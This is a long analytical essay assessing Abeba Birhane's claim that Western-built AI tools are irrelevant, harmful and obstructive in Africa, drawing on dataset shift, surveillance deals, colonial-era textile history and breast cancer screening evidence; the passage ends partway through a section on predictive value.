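# Western-built AI tools in Africa: poor fit, harm and the effect on local products

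## What Birhane argued

Companies in North America, Europe and China build much of the artificial intelligence (AI) that people in Africa use, from the filters on social media to the scoring systems behind phone loans. These tools may not work as well in Lagos or Addis Ababa as they did where their makers tested them, and a country that buys its software abroad may never develop its own. In 2020 the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane raised both concerns, arguing that AI tools made in the West may be irrelevant or harmful in Africa and that importing them holds back local products. She used the term "algorithmic colonialism" for the wider pattern in which corporations come to control a society through its digital infrastructure and algorithms.

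Birhane comes from Ethiopia and took her doctorate at University College Dublin. In 2020 she and Vinay Prabhu, a machine-learning scientist, found racist and misogynistic labels in some of the large image collections that engineers use to train vision systems. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology then took one of the collections down. She now teaches at Trinity College Dublin, where she founded the AI Accountability Lab, and she has served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

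### From magazine essay to journal article

Birhane's argument grew out of CyFyAfrica, a technology conference she attended in Tangier, Morocco, in June 2019, where she thought the enthusiasts had drowned out the few critics. One of the hosts, the Observer Research Foundation, invited speakers to write for its journal, but the editorial board rejected her piece as too critical. *Real Life*, a magazine funded by Snapchat, published it that July.

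In this early version, *The Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane (2019) mainly criticised firms for treating the data people leave on their phones as raw material that is free to take. African firms do this too, she wrote, and her examples of start-ups that gather all the data they can were Printivo in Nigeria and Mydawa in Kenya. She asked Africans to find out what an AI tool is for, who benefits and who might lose before importing it, and to scrutinise the systems they build themselves. She did not yet argue that imports hold back local software.

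That came a year later, in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), a longer version for the law and technology journal *SCRIPTed*.

### Three claims in one sentence

Birhane's central argument in the 2020 article is that importing AI tools made in the West by Western technologists may be irrelevant and harmful, because the tools do not transfer to settings other than the ones their makers designed, trained and tested them for. Birhane also calls importing them "an obstacle that hinders the development of local products". The claims about irrelevance, harm and local products each need their own evidence.

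Birhane argues that Western-built AI tools can be irrelevant in Africa, meaning that they do not serve a local need. Societies differ in what they count as a serious problem, what they accept as a solution and which personal information they regard as sensitive. Birhane holds that engineers build their own society's priorities into a tool, so it may fail elsewhere or address something that is not a problem there. Few people would dispute that societies differ. The claim about engineers is weaker, because a company can study a foreign society before it builds anything for it. The argument therefore shows that a foreign tool may be irrelevant, but not that it must be.

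Birhane argues that Western-built AI tools harm people. Clinics, lenders and police forces act on a system's output, so a bad fit can lead to a wrong diagnosis or a refused service, though her medical example, mammography, is not AI. Some of the harms in the article have little to do with fit. Kenya's planned biometric identity scheme required papers, such as a birth certificate, that some ethnic and religious minorities had long struggled to get. People without them would have trouble registering a business, finding work or travelling. The same rule would have excluded the same people even if Kenyan engineers had written all of the scheme's software.

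Birhane argues that imports hold back local products and leave the continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure, but does not explain how this happens. Presumably buyers spend their money abroad, and local programmers spend their careers installing foreign products instead of developing local ones.

One of these claims can be true without the others, and they are partly in tension. A tool that nobody needs should take few customers from local firms, unless a ministry or a donor pays for it. A foreign product is most likely to ruin a local firm if it is good. Evidence that an imported tool works well in Africa therefore counts against the claim that such tools are irrelevant there, but may support the claim that they obstruct local products.

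Birhane also states these claims more strongly in some places than in others. The body of the article has Western-developed AI as something that "may" be irrelevant or harmful, but states without qualification that it obstructs local products. In the abstract, Birhane drops the "may" and calls Western-developed AI "unfit for African problems". Taken literally, the abstract is wrong if even one imported tool works in one African clinic. The "may" claims would hold however many tools succeeded, because a single failure is enough to support them. Neither version gives much of a test. It would be more useful to know how often imported tools fail, which kinds fail, and what their makers or users could have done about it.

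The unqualified version is also hard to reconcile with another passage, in which Birhane says she is not rejecting AI in general, or even AI from the West. She objects to a business model in which large technology monopolies impose their own values and interests and stifle approaches that do not conform. She thinks good data and secure infrastructure could help African health care, education and farming, and that data on gender inequality in Ethiopia would be invaluable for policy.

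As an example of locally developed technology, she praises a model that recognises early disease in cassava, a staple root crop, and mistakenly credits it to Wayua, "a Kenyan researcher and her team". In the article she cites, MIT Technology Review's *The future of AI research is in Africa*, the cassava model is Google's, and Charity Wayua appears as the head of IBM's research centre in Nairobi. Before opening its laboratory in Ghana, Google had worked with farmers in rural Tanzania, learned how much of the harvest they lost to crop disease, and made a model that runs on a farmer's phone without an internet connection.

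The local example was therefore Western-built, in the sense that an organisation based in North America or Europe designed and trained it. The slip matters because the example contradicts the step about engineers: a Western company looked at an African need first and built for it. Birhane could have made her point equally well with an African-built tool for the same job, such as Mcrops, developed by Ernest Mwebaze, a lecturer at Makerere University in Uganda. Quartz's *The most impactful AI research isn't happening in Silicon Valley* describes how a farmer uses Mcrops to photograph a cassava plant with a smartphone and learn whether it is infected.

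### Where the Nigerian figure comes from

Birhane gives one figure to support her claim that Western technology obstructs local products. She writes that Nigeria imports 90% of all the software used in the country, and that local production has shrunk to add-ons for mainstream packages.

She quotes this from Knowledge Commons Brasil's *Digital Colonialism & the Internet as a Tool of Cultural Hegemony*, an advocacy page on the power of northern companies over the internet. A footnote there leads to a post on the blog Silicon Africa, which leads to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. In UNCTAD's *Information Economy Report 2012*, the number is in a box about Nigeria, based on information from a trade association, the Institute of Software Practitioners of Nigeria. The box cites a draft of the Nigerian government's technology policy for the claim that foreign software makes up more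 than 90% of all software used in the country.

UNCTAD's original figure was for "foreign" software, which is a broader category than "Western". It covers all kinds of software, including office programs and operating systems, and describes the situation around 2012. UNCTAD does not explain whether the figure is a share of spending or of installed copies, and it warned that recent data on the Nigerian market were limited.

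A bigger problem is that a market share alone is not evidence of what caused it. Foreign software could hold 90% of the market because imports crushed a local industry or because there was never much of one. UNCTAD leaned towards the second explanation, saying that policymakers had long neglected software and that the country came to depend on imports as a result.

Nigerian officials, by contrast, blamed over-dependence on imports for lost economic opportunity and limited capacity at home. They did so in the part of the national policy that survives as ICT Policy Africa's *Local Content In Software and Hardware Development*, where they acknowledged that people also cite high production costs and a shortage of expertise. Soriyan and Heeks surveyed the sector in 2004 for *A Profile of Nigeria's Software Industry* and counted more than 100 firms, most with between 11 and 50 staff. Most of the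 work consisted of installing imported packages, customising them and training people to use them. Soriyan and Heeks also saw signs that firms were writing less software of their own, and advised them to look for markets with some protection from imports. These signs of decline support Birhane's argument better than the 90% figure does, because they point to a change over time, but they do not show that imports were the cause.

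Foreign software could plausibly either hurt or help local products. UNCTAD said that makers of foreign packages can spend heavily on research and advertising, and that people often copy expensive packages illegally, which leaves little demand for a cheaper local alternative. It also said that firms in poor countries commonly start by reselling and servicing foreign software, and learn enough from this to make their own products.

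Something like that may be happening in Nigeria now. In News Agency of Nigeria's *Nigerian App Developers Hit $1m sales milestone in 2025*, the head of the government's technology-transfer office says that many of the developers behind the $1m in sales were only doing support work for foreign companies three years earlier. She was praising her own agency's policy, which obliges foreign technology firms to pass part of their service fees to local partners, so even by her account the developers' progress depended partly on compulsion. The sales are also tiny compared with the $1 billion a year that Nigeria spent on imported software, according to an official estimate reported in Adepoju (2016), *Nigeria ready to spend billions on ICT importation*.

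None of this disproves the claim that Western-built AI obstructs local products, but it leaves the claim with little support in the article that made it. The Nigerian figures are not about AI.

### Cameras in Johannesburg and Harare

A different problem is that several of the tools in Birhane's examples of harm are not plainly Western. Facebook's project to map Africa's population from satellite images is Western, as are the loan apps Tala and Branch, which have their headquarters in California. The label applies less clearly to the surveillance tools.

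Birhane writes at some length about Vumacam, a company that runs a network of street cameras in Johannesburg. Her main source is Michael Kwet's article for Vice, *Smart CCTV Networks Are Driving an AI-Powered Apartheid in South Africa*. She reports that the behaviour the software flags as unusual is mostly that of Black people, most often manual labourers such as construction workers.

When Vumacam was rolling out its first cameras, TechCentral reported that Vumatel, a South African fibre-network company, owned 51% of it and Imfezeko Holdings owned 49%. Vumacam's co-founder, Ricky Croock, had earlier run a private security firm that began using a video-analysis program called iSentry around 2008, and Vumacam kept using it. According to IntelexVision's *Vumacam Case Study*, which is the supplier's marketing material, iSentry monitors many camera feeds at once and alerts an operator to suspicious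 behaviour. It runs on video software from Milestone. IPVM's *The Other 'Milestone' Just Got Acquired* explains that Milestone is based in Denmark and wholly owned by Canon, a Japanese company.

The operator was South African, and at least part of the software was foreign. Reporters for the Pulitzer Center reported that companies abroad were "dumping" surveillance technology on the country and that a security industry used to high crime welcomed it. If the cameras do single out Black labourers in the suburbs, the cause might be foreign training data. It might equally be what South African guards and their clients already consider out of place, and software written in Johannesburg could reproduce those judgments too.

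Harare is a clearer case. Zimbabwe agreed to deploy face recognition from the Chinese company CloudWalk in its capital. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Exporting Repression* treats the deal as part of China's wider export of surveillance technology, and Birhane names China in a footnote. She doubted that such systems would be accurate in African cities, because their makers train them on unrepresentative collections of faces.

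CloudWalk's chief executive shared the worry. In Quartz's *China is exporting facial recognition software to Africa, expanding its vast database*, he says the differences between technology for Asian and Black faces are relatively large, in bone structure as well as colour. His company had adjusted its system for darker skin and wanted Zimbabwean faces to train it further. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China's AI aspirations) threw a wrench* (2020) reports that the agreement allowed this. It is less certain whether CloudWalk ever received the faces. In May 2018, Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages* reported that the company was still waiting for the government's database and was using data it had collected itself.

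Birhane's argument faces a difficulty because the obvious way to fix a tool that fits badly is to take more data from the people it will be used on, and she objects to taking that data. A supplier can improve the fit and deepen the extraction at the same time. A government that wants accurate face recognition has to decide whether it also wants the face database.

The market has since moved further from the picture of Western dominance, at least in surveillance. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network, which found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI-powered surveillance, including more than $470 million by Nigeria. Soft loans from Chinese banks paid for much of it. CMS's *AI Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* adds that borrowers had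 to buy equipment from suppliers such as Hikvision, Huawei and ZTE. Such loans shut out local suppliers by contract, which is a more definite mechanism for obstruction than any in Birhane's article, though it is Chinese rather than Western. Much of her argument would still hold if "foreign" replaced "Western" throughout, but not all the companies she blames would still belong in it.

### How a model fails in a new place

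Testing irrelevance and harm on real cases takes a few technical ideas.

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. For example, it might turn a photograph of a leaf into "diseased" or "healthy", or a phone record into the probability that a borrower repays. Engineers collect many examples, called training data, and a program adjusts the function's internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples. Engineers train a large language model on very large amounts of text so that it can produce and interpret language.

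The training data has a probability distribution, P(x, y), which describes how common each input x is and how often each outcome y occurs with it. Dataset shift is a difference between that distribution and the distribution of the data the model is used on. It takes three basic forms.

The distribution of inputs, P(x), can change while their relationship to the outcome stays the same. CloudWalk's problem in Harare was largely of this kind. A model may still work if what it learned also holds for the new inputs, but its training data included few of them, and its errors tend to be concentrated on them. Adding more examples from the new setting usually helps.

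The frequency of the outcome, P(y), can change. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a cassava model catches 90% of diseased plants and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. In a field of 1,000 plants with 100 diseased, it flags 90 diseased and 90 healthy plants, so half of its alarms are right. In a field where only 10 plants in 1,000 are diseased, it flags 9 diseased and 99 healthy plants, so about one alarm in twelve is right. Diseased leaves look the same in both fields and the model has not changed, but a farmer who pulls up every flagged plant in the second field destroys mostly healthy ones. This can be easy to fix, because someone who knows how common the disease is locally can correct the model's probabilities and set a new threshold for the alarm.

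The link between input and outcome can also change. This link is written P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the input. For example, a lender's model might learn that borrowers whose phones are off for two days tend to miss payments. That might be a real signal where the power supply is steady, but it means very little where the power fails every week. This form is the hardest to catch because the inputs can look normal and the mistakes appear only once the outcomes are known. Correcting it requires outcome data from the new place.

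Real transfers mix all three.

A model can also fail by solving the wrong problem. An accuracy score cannot reveal this, because it only compares the model's answers with the right answers to a question its makers chose. Birhane makes this complaint about prediction in lending and policing. Systems forecast who will default or commit the next crime, she writes, while hardly anyone asks why people commit crimes or what would help those who come out of prison. She also argues that detecting a disease through mammography does a patient little good where treatment is out of reach. High accuracy in an African setting therefore does not show that a tool is relevant. That requires evidence that something improved for the people concerned, such as their health or their harvest. Evidence of obstruction has to come from what happens to other firms, because obstruction is not a property of the model.

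Large language models complicate Birhane's argument, which she made before they reached the general public. Developers do not design them for one task in one place, so nearly every specific use is a transfer of some sort. Responsibility is also divided, since one company may train the model, another may build a product on it, and a hospital or bank may operate the product, possibly in three different countries.

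### Evidence before adoption

Birhane has since shifted her emphasis from warning about possible harm to asking for proof of benefit. In *AI for Good*, an interview the AI Now Institute published in February before a government summit in India, Birhane (2026) argues that hunger, gendered violence and poor access to education are political problems that no technology will solve. She says governments are making policy and investing heavily on the basis of "potentials and promises", mostly from companies with something to sell. She wants them to ask whether there is sound empirical evidence for the claimed benefits.

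This is easier to apply than "may be irrelevant and harmful", because it puts the burden of proof on the seller and a trial can show whether the seller has met it. But she also says in the interview that while AI may bring surface improvements, such as better access to services, she suspects that the damage underneath is gradual and will take a while to notice. A trial that runs for some months and measures one outcome could find a real benefit and miss that kind of damage.

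Birhane would put the money into small, community-driven projects, many of which, she says, already do excellent work without advertising themselves as "AI for good". She names none of them and cites no evaluation of their results, so a government that took her advice would need to ask them for the same evidence it asks of Google.

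## The comparison with colonial rule

Birhane uses the term "algorithmic colonialism" to liken the spread of Western AI in Africa to colonial rule. In her account, technology companies now reorder societies for their own benefit, as colonial powers did. They use infrastructure instead of force, and companies have taken the lead from governments, though she allows that the line between companies and governments is fuzzy. A reader could accept her claims about irrelevance, harm and obstruction without accepting the comparison with colonial rule.

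Companies as well as governments ruled colonies, so the shift from governments to companies in this comparison is smaller than it sounds. The East India Company ruled much of India until 1858, and the Royal Niger Company governed territory in what is now Nigeria until 1900. Both were businesses with shareholders, but they also had soldiers, courts and the power to tax. Facebook and Google have none of these, so the claim that most needs defending is that infrastructure has replaced force.

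### Conquest by declaration

Birhane draws on Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard business scholar, to explain how a company conquers without force. Zuboff uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for the trade in predictions about people's behaviour. In an interview with Naughton (2019), *'The goal is to automate us'*, she says the Spanish conquest of the Caribbean had three phases. The invaders used legalistic measures to make the invasion look justified, declared that the land belonged to the Spanish crown and the pope, and founded a town to back up the declaration. Zuboff thinks Google did something similar when it declared that it could take the web for its search engine and, later, people's private experience for advertising.

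When Zuboff tells Naughton "We are the native peoples now," she means everyone who uses these services, and her pattern fits a Google user in Ohio as well as one in Accra. An argument about Africa in particular needs to identify something different there. One possible difference is weaker law. Salami (2024) writes in *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development* that only 36 of Africa's 54 countries had data protection laws in 2023, and only 26 of those had an authority to enforce them. But the United States had no general federal privacy law at the time.

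Birhane's main example of conquest by declaration is a Facebook map. She writes that in 2016 the company declared it was mapping population density across most of Africa, and so gave itself authority over what counts as legitimate knowledge of the continent's population. Her date is slightly off, since Facebook finished mapping most of Africa only in 2019, according to Axios' *A worldwide census from the sky* (2019). Nextgov's *Facebook Is Making a Map of Everyone in the World* (2016) lists Nigeria, Kenya and Uganda among the first countries, along with India, Turkey, Ukraine and Uzbekistan.

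Facebook explained the method in *Open population datasets and open challenges*. Its software looked for buildings in commercially available satellite images. Columbia University then used census data to estimate how many people lived in them, and the World Bank checked the results against household surveys. In Malawi the software missed about 6% of the houses in the survey. Facebook wanted to know how far people lived from towns so that it could design ways of getting them online, and it found that 99% of the population of 23 countries lived within 63 km of a city. It also published the data, and the Red Cross used the maps in Malawi. Quartz's *Facebook is using AI to map exactly where Africa's fast-growing population lives* describes how the maps helped operators of small electricity grids in Tanzania decide where to build.

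Facebook's population map fits Zuboff's three phases poorly. Facebook claimed no ownership of what it mapped, gave the map away and did nothing to stop a government or a rival from making a better one. Birhane says the project treated Africans' movements and activities as free to take, but the map shows roughly how many people live in a place. Facebook's *Helping Organizations Respond to Health Emergencies* (2019) also states that the company used none of its users' data.

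Her suspicion of the motive is sounder, since more people online meant more people on Facebook. A modest version of her point about authority is sounder too. Facebook intentionally left Ethiopia, Somalia, Sudan and South Sudan out of *Continent of Africa*, its file of maps for the whole continent, according to the file's notes, although it released Ethiopia separately. It may have had good reasons, such as the danger of showing armed groups where people live. Still, an aid agency that comes to rely on such a map depends on a company in California to decide who is on it.

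A better example would have been Free Basics, Facebook's scheme to offer free access to a limited set of online services in poorer countries. Salami cites reporting that it let the company collect large amounts of data about users while showing them mostly Western content. The scheme gave Facebook real power as a gatekeeper, but India rejected it in 2016, which a colony could not have done.

### What outlasts an empire

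Mohamed, Png and Isaac make a more careful version of the comparison in *Decolonial AI* (2020). Two of them worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. They distinguish colonialism, in which a foreign power seizes territory, exploits labour and directly controls a society, from coloniality, the patterns of power and knowledge that began under colonial rule and outlast it. For example, an independent country may still teach in the coloniser's language. They use "algorithmic coloniality" to describe how algorithms help continue these patterns by affecting who gets resources, how people behave and who suffers discrimination.

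This claim can be true even if no company intends a conquest, so it is easier to defend than Birhane's version. It is also harder to refute, because most trade between rich and poor countries follows old colonial lines to some degree, and so one can describe almost any inequality in technology as a lasting colonial pattern.

Mohamed and colleagues sort the cases under three headings:

- **Algorithmic oppression** means that automated decisions keep one social group below another, as when a police force predicts crime from records of discriminatory policing.
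- **Algorithmic exploitation** means that the industry takes unfair advantage of people, for example by paying very little for the labelling of training data.
- **Algorithmic dispossession** means that rules concentrate power, assets or rights in a few hands. Their examples include AI ethics guidelines that rich countries wrote with little African participation.

Having no say in a guideline is a long way from losing one's land, and "dispossession" has to stretch to cover it.

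Mohamed and colleagues' best-known African example, which they class as exploitation, is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election. They write that the company tested its tools there, partly because data protection was weaker than in Britain, and intended to use them later in American and British elections. They call this "ethics dumping", the export of practices that would be unacceptable or illegal at home.

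The order of events supports this for Nigeria but not for Kenya. Kenyans voted in August 2017, after the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election. The account also leaves out the firm's customers. The Guardian reported in 2018 that a Nigerian billionaire had hired the firm to help re-elect President Goodluck Jonathan.

Salami applies the three headings to Africa. Mohamed and colleagues cite a study of African Americans' English on Twitter, in which hate-speech filters marked Black vernacular as toxic. Salami writes that the filters "identify African languages as toxic", which is a different claim and needs separate evidence.

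### Empires of software and of data

Michael Kwet, whose reporting on Johannesburg's cameras Birhane relied on, emphasizes ownership. *Digital colonialism* (2019) uses South Africa to argue that American companies control the software, hardware and networks on which everything else runs. A later essay with the same title defines digital colonialism as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially. Kwet's best evidence comes from schools. Microsoft had contracts with at least five of South Africa's nine provincial education departments and trained teachers to use its products, so future programmers grow up with them. Kwet also describes a feedback loop in AI, in which the firm with the most data makes the best service, attracts the most users and so gets still more data. This is a specific way for large firms to obstruct local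 products, though it would work just as well against small firms outside Africa, such as in Portugal.

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias focus more on the data that passes through the network than on who owns it. They set out their theory in *Data colonialism* (2018), and in *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019) they insist that they use the word colonialism "not as a metaphor". Colonisers took land and labour and made the taking look normal, and the proceeds helped to pay for industrial capitalism. Couldry and Mejias think companies are now doing the same with human life, by arranging it so that it constantly yields data, and that this may pay for some later form of capitalism. They borrow from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist and defender of colonial conquest, who held that a European's scientific survey of unknown land gave him a true title to it. Schmitt's remark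 is relevant to the map Birhane discusses, although Facebook's survey gave it no title to anything. Couldry and Mejias also count Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent among the colonisers and people everywhere among the colonised, so their theory does not treat Africa as a special case.

### British cloth and Indian weavers

Kwet's description of classic colonialism includes cheap manufactured goods that undermined southern markets. This part of the comparison bears on obstruction, and historians have argued about its most famous case, Indian cotton cloth, for more than a century. In the early 1700s India was the world's leading exporter of cotton cloth. By the mid-1800s it had lost its foreign markets, and by about 1880 imports, nearly all of them British, supplied more than half the cloth Indians bought.

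*Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India* (2008), by David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson, puts India's share of world industrial output at about 25% in 1750 and 2% in 1900. The fall in share overstates the loss, because factory output in Europe and America grew so much that India's share would have collapsed even if its own output had stayed the same. In *De-industrialization in India in the Nineteenth Century* (1976), Amiya Bagchi looked for an absolute decline. He estimated that the share of people in part of Bihar who lived by industry fell from 18.6% around 1810 to 8.5% in 1901. Marika Vicziany replied in 1979 that the survey behind the 1810 figure was too unreliable for such a comparison.

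British policy hurt Indian producers. Parliament banned most printed Indian cottons in the early 1700s, and by 1813 British duties on Indian cloth had reached 70 or 80%, according to the nineteenth-century historian Horace Hayman Wilson. British cloth entered India at a duty of a few per cent. In Bengal, the East India Company used its political power to force weavers to sell to it at low prices. In 1896, the colonial government put a 3.5% tax on cloth from India's own mills so that a small duty on imported cloth would give those mills no advantage over Lancashire's.

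British cloth also became far cheaper to make. Stanley Chapman's *The Cotton Industry in the Industrial Revolution* (1972) estimates that an Indian hand spinner needed more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton, while a British worker needed about 300 with the machines of the 1790s and about 135 by 1825. Competition from these machines was enough to ruin hand spinners even without a tariff. Stephen Broadberry and Bishnupriya Gupta's *Lancashire, India, and Shifting Competitive Advantage in Cotton Textiles* (2009) traces the machines to wages. British wages were more than four times as high as Indian ones in the early 1700s, so British employers had far more to gain from saving labour.

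Clingingsmith and Williamson blame the decline from about 1760 to 1810 mainly on the break-up of the Mughal empire and a run of droughts, which raised the price of grain and therefore the wages weavers needed. They blame the decline after 1810 mainly on Britain's rising productivity. Prasannan Parthasarathi gives policy a much larger role in *Why Europe Grew Rich and Asia Did Not* (2011). He argues that British manufacturers learned to copy Indian cloth while those early bans protected them, and that the British state helped its industry in ways the colonial state in India did not.

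Historians disagree on how to divide the blame between cheaper British production and colonial rule, though the two partly explain different things. British cloth won mostly because it was cheaper to produce. Because of colonial rule, India could not respond as the United States did, by taxing British cloth while its own manufacturers learned the trade.

The damage was also uneven. Tirthankar Roy shows in *Traditional Industry in the Economy of Colonial India* (1999) that many hand weavers survived, partly because they could buy cheap machine-made yarn. Imported yarn ruined the hand spinners who competed with it but helped some of the weavers who used it. If the parallel with AI holds, imported language models will hurt Nigerian companies that train their own but may help those that build apps on the imported ones.

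### Rodney's version for Africa

The Guyanese historian Walter Rodney made a parallel argument in *How Europe Underdeveloped Africa* (1972). African weavers had skill and customers, he wrote, but European traders brought in cloth in bulk and took the growing part of the market. Some weavers gave up. Others kept making special styles by hand for local buyers and had no reason to develop larger-scale methods. Rodney called this technological arrest. He added that African rulers saw the problem. In the 1700s Opoku Ware, the king of Asante in present-day Ghana, asked Europeans to help him set up workshops, without success.

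Much of this happened before European powers ruled more than a few coastal places in Africa. Rodney's argument about cloth is therefore closer than the Indian case to the situation Birhane describes, because it concerns imports that hold back local producers in countries that still govern themselves. But the slave trade was taking away workers at the same time, so the effect of the cloth is hard to isolate. Weaving also survived better than Rodney suggests in parts of West Africa, including the city of Kano, where it was still a large trade when the British arrived.

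Rodney is central to the current debate. Barrett (2026), in *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa*, an essay for the research institute Data & Society, adopts his conclusion that Africa can develop only by breaking its dependent relationships with the powers that profit from them. Barrett compares data to cash crops. Lenders pressed African countries to grow crops for foreign buyers, and when prices fell late in the twentieth century, the growers suffered. She fears the same for African projects that collect data mainly to make foreign companies' datasets more diverse. Depending on one kind of buyer is dangerous. But unlike a farmer who sells cocoa, a group that licenses recordings of spoken Yoruba can keep a copy and train its own model on it, if the contract allows this.

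### Violence, agency and other empires

The most obvious objection to the comparison is moral. Colonial governments killed people, took their land and forced them to work, while a person in Nairobi chooses to install WhatsApp. Using the same word for both may make colonial crimes seem less serious.

Couldry and Mejias reply that their comparison is with colonialism's economic role, which was to take resources and make the taking seem normal. They call consent "beside the point" because they think constant monitoring damages people's freedom even if people have agreed to it. *From Distorted Mirrors to Sovereign Reflections* (2026) argues that people cannot meaningfully refuse systems they need for banking, applying for jobs or seeing a doctor.

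The simpler reply is the better one, but it holds only where people have no real alternative, and it would also apply to a domestic bank or a state health system. It shows that some consent means little, but a lack of choice still differs from conquest because citizens can at least press their own parliament to regulate a bank or an app.

Another objection is that the comparison treats Africans only as victims. The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò makes this case against talk of decolonisation in general in *Against Decolonisation* (2022). He accepts the word for winning political and economic independence, but objects to extending it to every idea, language or institution with a colonial past, because Africans have long since taken up many of these and changed them for their own purposes. On this view, a Ghanaian engineer who adopts an American model may simply have judged it the best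 tool available.

Nanjala Nyabola, a Kenyan political analyst and critic of the technology industry, also complains that people talk about technology in Africa as if it acted by itself. According to her interviewer at the Nigerian magazine The Republic (2025), she wants to know where African agency is, "for good or for bad". Her complaint applies both to companies that promise to save the continent and to people who say those companies are conquering it.

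*The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026), an Africa Is a Country essay that the University of Cape Town republished in July, describes eight ways of framing AI on the continent. According to the essay, the anti-colonial frame is good at drawing attention to minerals, outsourced labour and foreign ownership, but it can "externalise agency too completely" and hide differences among Africans. Mohamed and colleagues had themselves warned against reducing people's lives to "West and the rest".

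Defenders of the comparison can answer part of this by pointing out that colonial rule also depended on local partners. The British governed northern Nigeria largely through its emirs, and it was still a colony. The fact that African politicians and investors profit from imported AI therefore does not refute the comparison. It does mean that a good account has to cover what they did and what they gained, and Birhane's includes little about either.

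Chinese companies complicate the charge of digital colonialism when it is made only against the West. Salami defines digital colonialism as something Western companies do, but then gives Huawei's part in building Kenya's 4G network as an example of the danger. Kwet argues that it is misleading to treat the US and China as equal empires, since American firms took 76% of the world's profits in software and services and Chinese firms took 10%. He admits that Huawei, Hikvision and TikTok are exceptions. A theory that included them would be less about Europe's empires and more about dependence in general.

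### What depends on the comparison

The claims that Western-built AI tools fit African conditions poorly, harm people and hold back local products do not depend on the comparison with colonial rule. Whether a tool misreads an X-ray or a lender misuses a borrower's contacts depends on the tool and the lender, not on Africa's colonial history. A cheap import can ruin a local producer in any country, including one that was never colonised.

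History is needed to explain why African countries entered the computer age with so little industry and capital of their own, and therefore buy more than they sell. Claims of justice also depend on it. If a company's advantage comes partly from an old wrong, people may be owed something even when the company provides good service at a fair price. How people see the problem also affects the remedies they propose. Someone who sees ordinary market power will ask for competition and privacy law. Couldry and Mejias reject even schemes to pay people for their data because, they say, payment would legitimise the taking. Their objection makes sense only if the taking is as wrong as they claim.

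The Indian case suggests a narrower use for the comparison. Colonial rule took customers from India, but more importantly it took the power to decide how to respond to imports. African governments formally have that power. The Cape Town essay warns that declaring authority is different from having control, especially for states that depend on foreign cloud computing, imported models and consultants. A government's contracts, loans and laws can show how much freedom it has and whether it has used it.

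## Screening for breast cancer and tuberculosis

Birhane's main medical example is mammography, the use of X-rays to look for breast cancer. She takes it from *Improving early detection of breast cancer in sub-Saharan Africa*, a 2019 review of published research by Black and Richmond, two public health researchers at the University of New South Wales. Mammography is not AI, but it is a useful example because it can work exactly as its makers intended and still do much less good in one place than in another.

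### Younger patients and later diagnoses

Early trials in rich countries found that organised mammography reduced deaths among women aged 50 and over. Black and Richmond expect a smaller benefit in sub-Saharan Africa. Women with breast cancer there are on average ten years younger at diagnosis than patients in rich countries, and about 70% are 50 or younger. Younger women tend to have denser breasts, and both dense tissue and tumours look white on a mammogram. Piso, Teer and colleagues (2026) add in *Advances in Breast Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment in Africa* that these ambiguous images often lead to false alarms, and then to biopsies that many patients cannot afford.

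African patients also reach a doctor late, and many wait more than six months after noticing a symptom before seeing one. Up to 80% have advanced cancer at diagnosis, compared with 15% in rich countries. In the 32 studies that Black and Richmond compared, the share of advanced cases ranged from 42% at a hospital in South Africa to 98% at one in Tanzania. Screening looks for tumours in women who have no symptoms, but a woman who has had a lump for six months needs a diagnosis and treatment, and may get neither. Around two-thirds of countries in the region had no radiotherapy, and existing centres could meet only 18% of the projected need.

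Even if an expert radiologist read every mammogram taken in Tanzania, the patients would still be young, many of their tumours would still be advanced, and radiotherapy would be no more available. AI could ease the shortage of radiologists in countries such as Ethiopia, which has about one for every 1.5 million people, compared with one for every 10,000 in the United States. But screening also requires mammography equipment. According to Piso and colleagues, Uganda reportedly has five mammography units, compared with more than 100 ultrasound machines suitable for examining breasts.

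Birhane slightly overstates the findings of Black and Richmond's review. She writes that it found mammography ineffective at reducing deaths in the region, and that self-examination and examination by a health worker serve African women better. Black and Richmond inferred that mammography would have a low benefit from the patients' age, the stage of their disease and the lack of treatment, without an African trial that measured deaths. They called the evidence for self-examination "disappointing". In two large trials, in Shanghai and Russia, women who learned to examine themselves did no better than other women and had twice as many biopsies of harmless lumps. It is only conjecture that self-examination might help more where most women seek care late.

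Black and Richmond preferred "clinical downstaging", which means getting women who already have symptoms to a doctor sooner. Health workers learn to examine breasts, and the public learns which signs to take seriously. A downstaging programme in Malaysia cut the share of late-stage breast cancers from 60% to 35% in four years. In Ghana, researchers estimated that an examination by a health worker every two years, combined with treatment, would cost about a tenth as much as mammography per year of healthy life gained.

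*Breast cancer screening in sub-Saharan Africa*, a systematic review, notes that the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends organised mammography programmes for well-resourced settings, and that assessments for poorer settings have found mammography not cost-effective. This is good evidence for the general idea behind Birhane's claim of irrelevance, that a success in one society can be the wrong priority in another, but it is not evidence about how well an AI tool transfers.

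### The same accuracy is worth less where cancer is rarer

Breast cancer is also less common in sub-Saharan Africa than in rich countries, although it kills a larger share of the women who get it. Black and Richmond point out that where the disease is less common, screening exposes more women to radiation and false alarms for each woman it helps. As with the cassava model, this is true even if the test is equally accurate everywhere.

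A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. What a flagged woman wants to know is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the disease. It depends on prevalence, the share of everyone tested who has it:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

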